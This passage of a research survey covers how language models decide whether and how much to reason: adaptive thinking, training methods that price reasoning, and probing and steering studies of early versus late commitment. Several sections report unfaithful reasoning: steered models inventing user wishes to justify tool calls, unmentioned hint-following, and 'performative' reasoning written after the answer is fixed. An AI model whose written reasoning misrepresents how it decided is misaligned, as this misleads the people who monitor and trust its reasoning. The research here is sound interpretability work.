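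Refusal is only one preference, and a heavily trained one. Much less is known about how a looped model ranks ordinary outcomes. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports that a probe of such a model could identify which of two replies a person had preferred in about 61 per cent of pairs, but the model may not share those preferences. A more direct experiment would offer a model the same choices between outcomes at several depths, including depths at which its accuracy has stopped improving, so that better accuracy could not explain a change in its choices.

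## Language models that choose whether to write out their reasoning

A looped network's extra steps leave no text behind. Most language models get extra computation more visibly, by writing. A language model produces one token per pass through its network, and each token becomes input for the next pass, so a model that writes out intermediate steps can build on them. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and a reasoning mode is a setting in which the model writes one before it answers. A long chain of thought may try several approaches, check them and turn back, which makes it a form of explicit search. A model that answers at once relies on its fast policy. (Whether the written steps actually produce the answer is a separate question.)

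### Who makes the choice

Until recently, users usually turned a model's reasoning mode on or off themselves. The companies that sell the most capable models now largely let the model decide. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its version adaptive thinking. According to Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*, the model decides for each request whether to think and how much. Users can still set an effort level, which affects how deeply it thinks.

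According to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a guide to Claude models on Amazon's cloud service, users can turn thinking off in the older Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2 reject any request to turn it off, though Sonnet 5.5 lets users turn off up-front thinking at high effort or below. Haiku 5.5 lets users turn off all thinking at those levels.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five effort levels for that model, from low to max, and no option to turn reasoning off. GPT-6.1 Sol has the same five levels, but GPT-6.1 Terra, a faster model, can also run without reasoning. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reason by default and no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off.

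Asking a model not to think is a weaker control. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* suggests adding "Answer directly without deliberating" to a message to discourage thinking. In Anthropic's tests, the instruction did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above.

A router, a separate program that sends each request either to a model that reasons or to one that doesn't, can also make the choice. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares a router called RouteLLM with single models that choose for themselves. On AIME 2024, a set of very hard competition problems, the router sent 31 per cent of problems to the model without reasoning and got 55.3 per cent right. Reasoning on every problem raised the score to 65.6 per cent. A single model trained to make the choice itself skipped reasoning on only 12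 per cent of problems and scored 65.2 per cent. Using a router also means maintaining two models.

### Putting a price on reasoning

Two methods from 2025 set the pattern for training a model to choose whether to write out its reasoning. In *AdaptThink*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) first tested how often reasoning helps. They took a 7-billion-parameter model that always reasoned and made it skip the reasoning by starting its reply with an empty thinking section. On the three easiest of five levels of competition maths, the model was about as accurate without reasoning as with it, and slightly more accurate on the easiest level. Reasoning clearly helped only on the harder problems.

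AdaptThink therefore trains a model to skip reasoning as often as it can without becoming less accurate than it was at the start. In practice, each answer receives the score

δ (if the model skipped reasoning) + 1 (if the answer is correct) − the starting model's average accuracy on that problem

and training makes answers with higher scores more likely. Skipping wins when the accuracy it loses is smaller than δ. Suppose δ is 0.05 and the model solves a problem 90 per cent of the time with reasoning. If it solves the problem 87 per cent of the time without, skipping scores 0.92 against 0.90, and the model learns to answer directly. If it solves the problem only 80 per cent of the time without, it learns to reason.

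This is close to the value of computation. The model compares the expected gain from thinking with a penalty that is the same for a hundred tokens of reasoning as for ten thousand. The gain measures only correctness, so a mistake on a trivial problem counts as much as one on an important problem.

A model that always reasons would never learn to answer directly, because it would produce no direct answers to learn from. Zhang and colleagues solved this by fixing the first token during training, so that half the answers to every problem began with reasoning and half skipped it. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the method cut average response length by 53 per cent across three maths tests and raised accuracy by an average of 2.4 percentage points. Making the original model skip reasoning every time lowered accuracy by 12.7 points.

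Fang, Ma and Wang (2025), in *Thinkless*, made the choice explicit with two control tokens, one for short answers and one for long reasoning. The model first learned both styles by imitating one model that reasons at length and another that answers concisely. It then learned which token to begin with through reinforcement learning. A correct short answer received a reward of 1, a correct long answer somewhat less, and any wrong answer −1. The table compares the result with the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which always reasons.

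| Test | Problems it reasoned on | Accuracy (original) | Average tokens (original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 27.3% (28.0%) | 7,099 (18,063) |
| MATH-500, competition maths | 52% | 81.8% (86.1%) | 2,555 (5,675) |
| Minerva Algebra | 26% | 94.6% (95.8%) | 1,144 (3,029) |
| GSM8K, school maths | 13% | 84.2% (83.5%) | 624 (1,919) |

In *When2Think*, Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model to decide both whether to reason and how much. A correct direct answer earns a full bonus, while a correct reasoned answer earns a bonus that shrinks with its length, and shrinks faster on easy problems. Reasoning of typical length keeps about 41 per cent of the bonus if the starting model always solves the problem, and about 91 per cent if it solves the problem one time in ten. The trained model reasoned more on harder tests, as intended. It reasoned on every AIME problem but used less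 than half the tokens, so all of that reduction came from shorter reasoning.

The trained model wrote out its reasoning on about a fifth of the easiest MATH-500 problems and more than 70 per cent of the hardest. On AIME 2024, it did so on every problem. With three attempts at each problem, it solved 56 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for the original model, and used 28 per cent fewer tokens. A version trained to reason every time did equally well on AIME, so the gain in accuracy came from learning to reason better. The option to skip reasoning mainly saved tokens on easier problems.

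### Three lengths of reasoning

Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, gave a model three options. The first token of its response is NoThink, Short or Long, and the same network that writes the answer chooses it. (NoThink permits a little reasoning but pushes the model to be quick.) A correct answer earns

NoThink: 1.3 × 0.99984ᴸ

Short: 1.2 × 0.99994ᴸ

Long: 1.0

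where L is the number of tokens after the choice. A correct answer of 256 tokens therefore earns 1.25 under NoThink, 1.18 under Short and 1.00 under Long. NoThink pays best up to about 800 tokens, Short from there to about 3,000, and Long beyond that. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a response that doesn't begin with one of the three options earns −0.5.

During training, an answer also counts as wrong if it runs past 1,024 tokens under NoThink or 3,000 under Short. Without these limits, the model could choose NoThink or Short and still reason at length.

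After 90 training steps, the model chose NoThink about 20 per cent of the time, Short 32 per cent and Long 47 per cent. It used NoThink for most of the easiest problems and Long for most of the hardest. Long was the most accurate mode early in training, when the researchers often assigned the mode, but became the least accurate once the model chose freely, because the model then used it for the hard problems.

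On MATH-500, the model scored 78.2 per cent, compared with 79.6 for the original, or 80.7 when the original also received the instruction to choose. Its average response was 41 per cent shorter, at 2,811 tokens instead of 4,796. To test whether choosing helped, Kassenaar and colleagues also trained models that always used one mode. Matching the three-way model's accuracy with fixed modes would have taken about 27 per cent more tokens. The three-way model also used fewer tokens than the original on tests it had not trained on, with 76 per cent fewer on school maths but only 12 per cent fewer on AIME, where most problems need long reasoning.

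All four methods trained the same small model, or a closely related one, on maths problems whose answers a program can check. They show that a model can learn to choose, but provide little evidence of how well the choice works on requests that have no correct answer.

### Trying each problem both ways

*Switch-Reasoner*, by Fang, Fu and colleagues (2026), covers a wider range of tasks. Its models take images as well as text and handle 11 kinds of task, from geometry to reading charts. The model can call reasoning as a tool before it answers. During training, the researchers also make the model attempt each problem several times with reasoning and several times without, and compare the success rates. If reasoning does clearly better, the model is rewarded for calling the tool on that problem and penalized for not calling it. If direct answers are reliable and do better than reasoned ones,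 the reward and penalty are swapped. Otherwise, the comparison adds no reward or penalty.

The paired comparison directly measures the benefit of reasoning for each problem, whereas most arbiters in earlier sections used a proxy such as unfamiliarity. The trained 4-billion-parameter model reasoned on 52 per cent of problems and scored 71.6 overall. A model trained to reason every time scored 70.7, and one trained never to reason scored 65.0. A version without the paired comparison scored 70.8 but reasoned on 86 per cent of problems.

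The model scored 67.2 in mathematics, compared with 71.9 for constant reasoning. This loss isn't visible in the overall score because the model did better on general questions about images, scoring 68.3 against 64.8. The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, also did worse in mathematics and better on general image questions. The arbiter had therefore learned to skip reasoning on some maths problems where it would have helped.

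### Collapse to a single mode

Training often drives a model to choose the same mode every time, either writing out its reasoning or answering directly. The model makes this choice with a single token. If one mode earns slightly more reward at first, the model uses it more often, which brings more practice and more reward in that mode, until the model stops using the other mode and can no longer learn when it would be better.

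The usual training method makes this worse. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, has a model answer the same problem several times, then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose a correct short answer gets a reward of 1 and a correct reasoned answer gets 0.5. If three short answers and one reasoned answer are all correct, the average is 0.875, so training discourages the reasoned answer. Xu and colleagues avoid this by comparing answers on correctness alone, then adding a small bonus for correct short ones. They also changed how training weights long responses. With both changes, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 3.6 points higher than constant reasoning and used 44 per cent fewer tokens.

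Standard GRPO is also slow to teach a model which mode to choose, because it spreads the learning signal over all the tokens in a response. The control token, which makes the choice, gets 1/300 of the signal in a 300-token answer and 1/5,000 in a 5,000-token one, so the model learns less about the choice from long answers than from short ones. Thinkless gives the control token a fixed weight whatever the length. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *AdaThinking-E*, found that standard GRPO made a document-reading model stop reasoning altogether, however hard the question. They train the choice separately, first rewarding uncertainty between the modes and later rewarding confidence in one.

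Some tasks also give the model nothing to learn about when to reason at length. Before their work on maths, Kassenaar and colleagues tried a short and a long mode on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. Every version collapsed to a single mode within 30 to 50 training steps. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens whatever the difficulty, and more tokens did not help the model solve the puzzles it failed. Because longer reasoning had no benefit, the size of the bonus for brevity determined which mode the model settled on. Even when the model always chose the short label, it wrote about as much as it did under the long one.

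Preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of answers with one marked as better, can fail in the other direction. *Ada-RS* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, which reasons by default, to handle online shoppers' requests by calling the right software tool. The model still reasoned every time after direct preference optimisation, a common method, with pairs that favoured correct answers over wrong ones and brief correct answers over long ones.

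Choosing the answer pairs more carefully, with a penalty for unnecessary reasoning, did not help. The model still reasoned on every request, and only 63.8 per cent of its tool calls were correct. When the researchers added a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answers, the model reasoned on 6.1 per cent of requests and 89.2 per cent of its tool calls were correct. The original method only widens the gap between the two answers in a pair, which can happen while both become less likely. That may be why the model never learned to begin with a direct answer.

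### Reasoning that nobody asked for

In November 2026, Ariel and colleagues showed that many models reason before answering even when they have no reasoning mode or it is turned off. All these methods assume that such models answer directly. Researchers usually measure the benefit of a chain of thought by subtracting a model's accuracy when asked for the answer alone from its accuracy when asked to reason first. In 16 of 20 published comparisons, nothing prevented the model from reasoning in the "direct" answer too.

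The researchers compared three conditions. In one, they asked the model to think step by step. In the requested baseline, they asked for only the final answer. In the forced baseline, they made the same request, wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply, and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens, which left no room to reason. They tested 36 models: 29 open-weight models with up to 35 billion parameters, six larger ones, and Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship run with its reasoning mode off.

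When asked for the answer alone, the 29 smaller models wrote more than 16 tokens on 43 per cent of questions in both school and competition maths, and on 32 per cent in a set of logic and language tasks. Individual models ranged from 0 to 100 per cent on school maths. Even when told never to show any working, they answered at length a third of the time.

To check whether the long answers contained reasoning, the researchers had another language model read about 2,500 of the answers and checked a sample of its judgements against those of human raters. Between 44 and 68 per cent of the long answers, depending on the test, included a step towards the solution that the question did not state, compared with at most 1 per cent of the short ones. Most of the other long answers just added text, such as a restatement of the question.

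The long answers were also more accurate. On competition maths, 38.0 per cent of them were correct, compared with 17.7 per cent of forced answers and 46.9 per cent of answers with a full chain of thought on the same questions. Short answers were about as accurate as forced ones.

Models were also more likely to write at length on harder questions. Ariel and colleagues scored the difficulty of each question by how often the other models got it wrong when forced to answer directly. Within each maths test, every 10 points of difficulty multiplied the odds of a long answer by 1.11. A model with a 40 per cent chance of answering an easy question at length would have about a 53 per cent chance of doing so on a question 50 points harder. The effect is modest, but it appeared in 23 of 28 models on school maths and 22 of 29 on competition maths.

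These models therefore arbitrate to some extent, although the experiment neither offered them a choice of modes nor rewarded them for choosing well. Ordinary training could easily produce this habit, since harder problems tend to come with longer worked solutions. When its reasoning mode is off, a language model gets more computation by writing ordinary text in its answer, much as the Sokoban network gains time by pacing.

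### What a direct answer has to be

Qwen4-Max was the most accurate of the 36 models on both maths tests, and its reasoning was the easiest to miss. When its reasoning mode was off and it was asked for the answer alone, it still gave long answers to 79 per cent of competition maths questions. All 80 of its long answers sampled from across the tests contained a reasoning step. A chain of thought improved its accuracy by only 2.7 points over its requested answers, but by 16.0 points over its forced answers.

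The long answers account for most of that difference. If long answers score like a full chain of thought and short ones score like forced answers, the requested baseline should show only the share of the benefit that comes from questions answered briefly. For Qwen4-Max, that share is 21 per cent of 16.0 points, or 3.4, close to the 2.7 observed. The same correction worked less well on school maths and failed on a test of facts from Wikipedia, where long answers were often just long names.

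Because models differ in how much they reason unasked, the baseline also affects comparisons between them. In about one pair of models in five, changing the baseline reversed which model gained more from a chain of thought. It also changed the sign of some apparent effects. Five example problems with answers but no working seemed to lower accuracy on school maths by 5.7 points when models were free to answer at length, but raised it by 2.9 points when they had to answer directly. The examples had almost stopped the models from reasoning unasked, cutting the share of long answers from 44 to 4 per cent.

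Asking a model to answer directly is still the right baseline for a company that will use the model that way, since it measures what customers will get. To find out what a model does without written reasoning, researchers have to force a direct answer by writing the start of the reply and cutting it short. This can change how some models answer, and it requires an interface that lets researchers write that opening. If a flagship model can't run with reasoning off, researchers can only ask for a direct answer, which they may not get.

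The same problem affects studies of models' preferences, including studies of how reasoning changes their moral judgements. Suppose a model would choose the safer of two options 20 per cent of the time when it answers directly and 60 per cent of the time after reasoning. If it reasons unasked as often as Qwen4-Max did on competition maths, a researcher who merely turns reasoning off will see the safer choice about 52 per cent of the time. The 40-point difference between the model's fast policy and its reasoning will look like 8 points, and the researcher may conclude that both reflect the same values.

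## Whether written reasoning makes a decision or follows it

A language model that writes out its reasoning may still decide with its fast policy. In early commitment, the model settles on a decision while it reads the request, and its chain of thought only elaborates that decision. In late commitment, the model reaches the decision through its chain of thought. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines commitment as the point where the model's own preference among the possible answers becomes stable, so a model can commit to a wrong answer.

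If a model decides early, its fast policy's ranking of outcomes predicts what it does, however carefully it compares the alternatives in writing. A consideration that comes up only in the writing can change the decision if the model makes it late.

Early and late commitment predict different results in three kinds of test. If the model commits early, before it writes its reasoning, a probe applied just before the reasoning starts should predict the decision better than the wording of the request does. Steering the model along the direction the probe found should change the decision about as often with reasoning off as with it on, and cutting the reasoning short should rarely change it. If the model commits late, while it writes its reasoning, the probe should predict the decision little better than the wording does until well into the reasoning. Steering should work mainly by changing what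 the model writes, and a model stopped halfway should often decide differently.

### Decisions that a probe can read in advance

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied a simple choice, whether to call a software tool. They used two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two sets of requests. In the first set, When2Call, the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or explain that the available tools can't help. The second, from the BFCL benchmark, mixes simple requests that a tool can handle with requests that no available tool fits.

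Probes trained on the model's activations predicted whether it would end up calling a tool. A probe's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen case with a tool call above a randomly chosen case without one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Before the first reasoning token, the probes scored above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The scores dipped about 5 per cent of the way into the reasoning and were close to 1 again by the end.

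The probe's readings of the model's choice before and at the end of the reasoning matched more than 80 per cent of the time. Two unrelated readings would match 51 per cent of the time if each indicated a call in 57 per cent of cases, which is how often a call is correct in When2Call. In the less than a fifth of cases where the readings differed, either the early reading was wrong or the model changed its choice while reasoning.

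To test whether the early signal affects the decision, the researchers took the average activations before decisions to call a tool and subtracted the average before decisions not to call one. They added this vector to make calls more likely, or subtracted it to make them less likely. This flipped 7 to 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. The table shows the results at the strongest settings, with 100 requests for each direction. GLM-Z1-9B could not run with reasoning off.

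| Model and benchmark | Calls prevented, reasoning on | Calls prevented, reasoning off | Calls induced, reasoning on | Calls induced, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 18% | 62% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 20% | 53% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | – | 21% | – |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | – | 79% | – |

As a control, the researchers steered with a vector from an unrelated task about true and false statements, and it flipped no decisions. The effect therefore depends on the vector's direction as well as its size.

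In three of the four comparisons, steering flipped two to three times as many of Qwen3-4B's decisions with reasoning on as with reasoning off. If the model had already decided before it began reasoning, steering should work about equally well in both modes. The early state looks more like a leaning than a settled decision, and the written reasoning helps turn it into one. A small steering effect can build up token by token over a long chain of thought.

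The researchers applied the vector while the model read the prompt and while it wrote, so they steered hundreds more tokens with reasoning on than with it off. Some of the flips may come from steering the reasoning itself rather than from changing the early state. Steering only the prompt would separate these two effects.

The decisions that flipped were probably the closer ones. In all eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction, the model had originally reasoned for longer, on average, about the decisions that flipped than about those that didn't. For example, when the researchers induced calls in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the original reasoning averaged 420 tokens for decisions that flipped and 158 for those that didn't.

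In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran similar tests on five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question. The table gives the same kind of probe score, averaged over the five models.

| Question | Probe score before reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
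|---|---|---|---|
| Is this action acceptable? | 0.996 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.996 | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 0.910 | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| Does this conclusion follow? | 0.748 | 68.6% | 78.2% |

The probes were almost perfect on the two tasks where reasoning hardly changed accuracy, and weakest on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. But reasoning helped nearly as much on the sports questions, where the early probes still scored 0.91. A model can apparently have a first answer that probes can detect and still improve on it by reasoning.

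Steering along the probe's direction changed answers more often than steering by the same amount in random directions, although strong random steering also flipped up to about half of the answers, as guessing would. Cox and colleagues steered every token after the prompt, including the answer, so some of the effect may come from changing the answer directly. In GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason, the early probes predicted answers considerably less well on every task except anachronisms. Steering had almost no effect in that model, even on anachronisms, so a probe can predict an answer in advance even when the direction tested doesn't control it.

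### Arguments for a decision already made

When steering changes a decision, the chain of thought often justifies the new decision. In one example from Esakkiraja and colleagues, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model responds that it can't play music. When steered towards calling a tool, it reasons that the user must want the volume tool and sets the volume to 100.

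The researchers had two other language models compare the reasoning before and after steering. The two judges agreed on the category of 58 of the calls induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In 53 of these, the steered model invented facts, settings or wishes of the user, and in the other five it noticed an obstacle and dismissed it. When steering prevented calls, the model instead hesitated for longer in most of the flipped cases. The difference may come partly from the task. A model pushed into a call it has no grounds for can justify the call only by making something up, whereas a model pushed away from a reasonable call can always find a reason to hesitate.

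Cox and colleagues distinguish two faults in steered reasoning. In confabulation, the model invents a premise that supports the new answer, for example that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the answer doesn't follow from them. One model correctly noted that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then judged a statement saying so to be implausible. The written argument can't have produced that answer, so steering must have produced it some other way.

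Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation requires intact reasoning, because the model has to choose falsehoods that fit its conclusion, but this holds for only some of the cases. In a sample of 200 steered answers, a language model judge labelled 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment, and 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. More than half of the sample therefore looks more like damaged reasoning than skilful argument. When the judge classified the sample again, it gave the same label in 81.5 per cent of cases.

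Models also rationalise without steering. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer placed in the model's own earlier reply, or a tag labelled as the correct choice. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers counted its reasoning as motivated. They kept only the responses whose reasoning did not mention the hint.

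Before the model began reasoning, probes could predict which responses would be motivated, with scores of 0.65 to 0.82. In a narrower test, the probes had to distinguish motivated answers from answers that matched the hint but that the model would have given without it. The early probes did about as well on this test as GPT-5 nano, a language model that read the whole chain of thought, and probes at the end of the reasoning did better.

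The early probes may be detecting doubt rather than a decision to follow the hint. A model that doesn't know the answer is presumably easier to sway, and hints did change more answers to common-sense questions than to algebra problems. In one setting, Mirtaheri and Belkin also found that a probe could identify the hinted option with 99 per cent accuracy at the start of the reasoning, close to the chance level of 25 per cent in the middle, and 95 per cent near the end. The model seems to return to the hint as it prepares to answer. In other tests, however, probes could usually identify the hinted option at the end even when the model had rejected it, so their success does not show that the model followed the hint.

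### What happens when the reasoning stops early

Researchers can also stop a model partway through its reasoning and make it answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with the large models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B in *Reasoning Theater*. At each point in the reasoning, they compared the forced answer with a probe's prediction and with the judgement of another language model that read the text so far. They call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were not.

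On MMLU, whose exam questions mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answer usually gave the final answer from the start, long before the reader could identify it. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured the gap between the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the two gaps were closer, at 0.435 and 0.227.

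In one example of performative reasoning, the probe put DeepSeek-R1's confidence about the meaning of "New World Order" above 90 per cent from the start, yet the model's written reasoning went through all four options three times. In another example, the probe initially predicted an answer that was correct for Python 2. The written reasoning then took into account that the question concerned Python 3, and the answer in the text and the probe's prediction changed together.

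Reconsiderations and sudden realisations were about half as common in responses where the probe's confidence never fell below 90 per cent, so such language isn't only for show. However, Boppana and colleagues found that the change in the probe's reading tended to come before the written one in some settings and after it in others.

Their probes combined activations from many tokens, because probes that read a single token performed near chance. The early dip that Esakkiraja and colleagues found with single-token probes could therefore mean that the information was stored at other tokens, rather than that the model became less certain of its choice.

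Even on problems that need reasoning, a model's answer can be settled well before its written reasoning ends. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) stopped three models after every sentence and measured their confidence in the answer, leaving out problems that a model could solve without reasoning. In GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to competition maths problems, confidence typically jumped at a single sentence, and the jump was 4.6 times as large as the change at the next most important sentence. Gemma 4 often reached this point after 13 to 23 per cent of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS after 43 to 68 per cent.

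Before the jump, the models often had some confidence in other answers and then abandoned them, as one would expect if the reasoning affected the decision. After it, the reasoning still included doubts and checks, but the answer hardly changed. Scalena and colleagues altered a fifth of the numbers in GPT-OSS's reasoning on hard maths problems. The model kept its answer 95 per cent of the time when the changes came after the jump, but only 61 per cent of the time when they came before it and the researchers removed the later text.

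A model may need its written steps to reach an answer even if the answer stays the same when a researcher corrupts those steps in the finished chain. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a model stopped after one step had fewer than 4 per cent of its correct answers available. Its accuracy rose to 14 per cent after two steps, 27 per cent after three and 56 per cent after the complete chain. But when models in the same experiments received a completed chain that stated an answer, they tended to copy that answer instead of following the steps.

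### A decision that becomes readable only at the end

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) found much stronger evidence of late commitment in Qwen3-8B, a larger relative of Qwen3-4B. The model follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak now or stay silent. Before the reasoning began, a probe for its decision scored 0.664. A classifier that used only the words of the conversation scored 0.631, and the difference is within the margin of error. The probe's score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then rose to 0.976 at the end.

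Mendi and Bent also trained a version of the model to decide without reasoning. A probe could read that version's decision from the prompt with a score of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the words alone. Their method can therefore detect an early decision.

Each opening in the conversation called for one of five kinds of help, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. A probe on the reasoning model identified the right kind 51 per cent of the time before the reasoning and 34 per cent at the end, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The model seems to recognise the situation first and then work out whether to speak.

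These results come from 196 examples with short, reconstructed conversations. On full conversations, the probe found a modest early signal beyond what could be predicted from the words alone, although the decision was much easier to detect at the end. By then the model may have written its conclusion, so part of the final score may come from that text.

Cutting the reasoning in half changed 27.7 per cent of decisions, while replacing all of it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3 per cent. Both interventions disrupt the usual format, which pushes the model towards speaking almost every time, as it does without reasoning. The content of the first half kept about 13 per cent of decisions from changing, a modest but reliable effect.

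### Reading the question instead of a decision

A probe can predict a decision from information about the request, even if the model has not yet made that decision. In the BFCL set, the available tools suit some requests and not others, so a probe that detected only whether a tool matched the request would predict most of the model's choices. Esakkiraja and colleagues do not report how well a classifier could do from the text alone, so it is unclear how much of their early scores reflects a decision.

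Simple features can be better predictors than probes. In one experiment in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), four measures of a problem's difficulty, including the length of the prompt, were better at predicting whether a model would answer correctly than any probe of its activations before the answer. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a probe for the option a model was about to reject was right on 2 per cent of pairs, while a baseline that used the text and the model's actual choice was right on 19.5 per cent.

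Beating such a baseline doesn't prove that the model has made a decision either. The baseline that Mendi and Bent used counts words, while a language model's activations also reflect what the words mean, so a probe could do better just by detecting the meaning of the request.

Even a perfect prediction doesn't show that the model has already made a decision. Someone who knows a driver's preferences and hears that Cedar Street is closed can predict that the driver will take the ring road, even before the driver has thought about it. The driver still has to work out the route, and would choose another if the ring road were closed too. AlphaZero's policy also learns to predict what its search will choose, but the search can choose a different move.

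*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) also warns that a failed probe does not show that a decision is absent, because the model may store it in a form the probe can't read. The flat scores in Mendi and Bent's experiment are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if every possible probe had failed.

Intervening on the activations can give stronger evidence, but the results differ between tasks. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026), probes could detect whether a model solving addition problems needed to carry a one, but changing that information produced the expected answer in at most 12.5 per cent of test cases. The written reasoning had a clearer effect, as chains of thought from the fully trained model made two earlier versions of it more accurate too. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026),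 by contrast, removing the direction associated with the answer changed whether one model was correct in up to 55 per cent of cases on a logic task.

### Why the results differ between tasks

The simplest explanation for these differing findings is that a model commits to a decision early when its fast policy can already handle the task. Many exam questions need only recall, and a model can often tell in one pass whether a tool fits a request. Logical deductions and graduate-level science problems depend on intermediate results that the model may not have until it writes them down. This would also explain why Boppana and colleagues found that, on MMLU, the largest model's answer was readable early, while the smallest model's became clear mainly in the second half of its reasoning.

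In Mendi and Bent's task, Qwen3-8B with reasoning off spoke at 98.9 per cent of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Because this fast policy speaks almost every time, it contains little information about when the reasoning model will stay silent, so an early probe can detect little about that decision.

Training matters too, but it can't explain all the differences. Early readings from GPT-OSS 20B were strong when Esakkiraja and colleagues tested it on tool calls, but much weaker on most of the questions that Cox and colleagues used. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the task or the way the researchers tested it.

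A model may also switch between the two patterns within a task. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) require causal evidence of planning. The model must represent a later word in advance, and suppressing that representation must change the next word and the words in between, and remove the later word. By this standard, the small model Gemma 2 2B planned some parts of its computer programs and improvised others. It also improvised the rhyme in a couplet where earlier research had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned ahead.

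Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement between the studies of tool calls and group conversations. Nobody has yet applied Mendi and Bent's controls to the tool-calling experiments. If the early probes still predicted the decisions much better than the text did, and steering only the prompt changed those decisions, the case for early commitment in tool calling would be considerably stronger.

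Reasoning can change what a model tends to do as well as how well it judges. When Qwen3-8B reasoned in the group conversations, its rate of wrong interruptions fell from 99 to 23 per cent, but the share of moments when it should have spoken and didn't rose from 3 to 58 per cent. Its overall performance improved, so better judgement probably explains part of the change. But its tendency to speak also fell sharply, and a ranking that puts speaking above silence predicts its behaviour well only when it doesn't reason.

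## Moral and preference judgements with reasoning on and off

Reasoning made Qwen3-8B much more likely to stay silent in group conversations. Two 2026 studies asked each model the same questions with its reasoning mode on and off, which can show whether reasoning also changes the outcomes a model prefers. One found that moral verdicts rarely changed, and the other found that preferences became more consistent in most of the models it tested.

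### A hundred moral scenarios

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on 100 moral scenarios. Some were versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Others concerned harmless taboos, theft by people in different circumstances, and current disputes such as autonomous weapons. Each model had to judge whether an action was permissible and choose one of six labels for the ethical framework it had applied. The two most common labels were utilitarian, which judges actions by their outcomes, and deontological, which judges them by duties and rights. Madur asked each question three times with reasoning on and three times with it off, and used the majority answer for each mode.

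Each model's weights stayed the same, and only the reasoning setting changed. Gemini 3 Flash still reasons a little at its lowest setting, so its "off" condition was minimal reasoning. Madur could not use the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro because it doesn't offer a setting that low.

| Model | Setting for "off" | Setting for "on" | Average reasoning tokens when on | Verdict changed | Framework changed |
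|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No thinking | Up to 1,024 tokens | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | No effort | Medium effort | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Minimal thinking | Low thinking | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

In every model, the stated framework changed more often than the verdict. Some of this difference would arise even if both changed at random, because there are six possible frameworks and only two possible verdicts. Answers also varied within the same mode. Across the three answers to each question, a model's verdict varied on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios and its framework on 4 to 22. Taking the majority answer removes some of this noise, but Madur reports no comparison between two full rounds in the same mode, so it is unclear how many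 of the changes came from reasoning.

Some models also reasoned very little. Claude wrote 33 tokens, perhaps two dozen words, so the 1 per cent of its verdicts that changed is weak evidence about the effect of longer reasoning. Qwen wrote 80 times as much and changed the most verdicts, but Gemini wrote over 500 tokens and changed as few as Claude.

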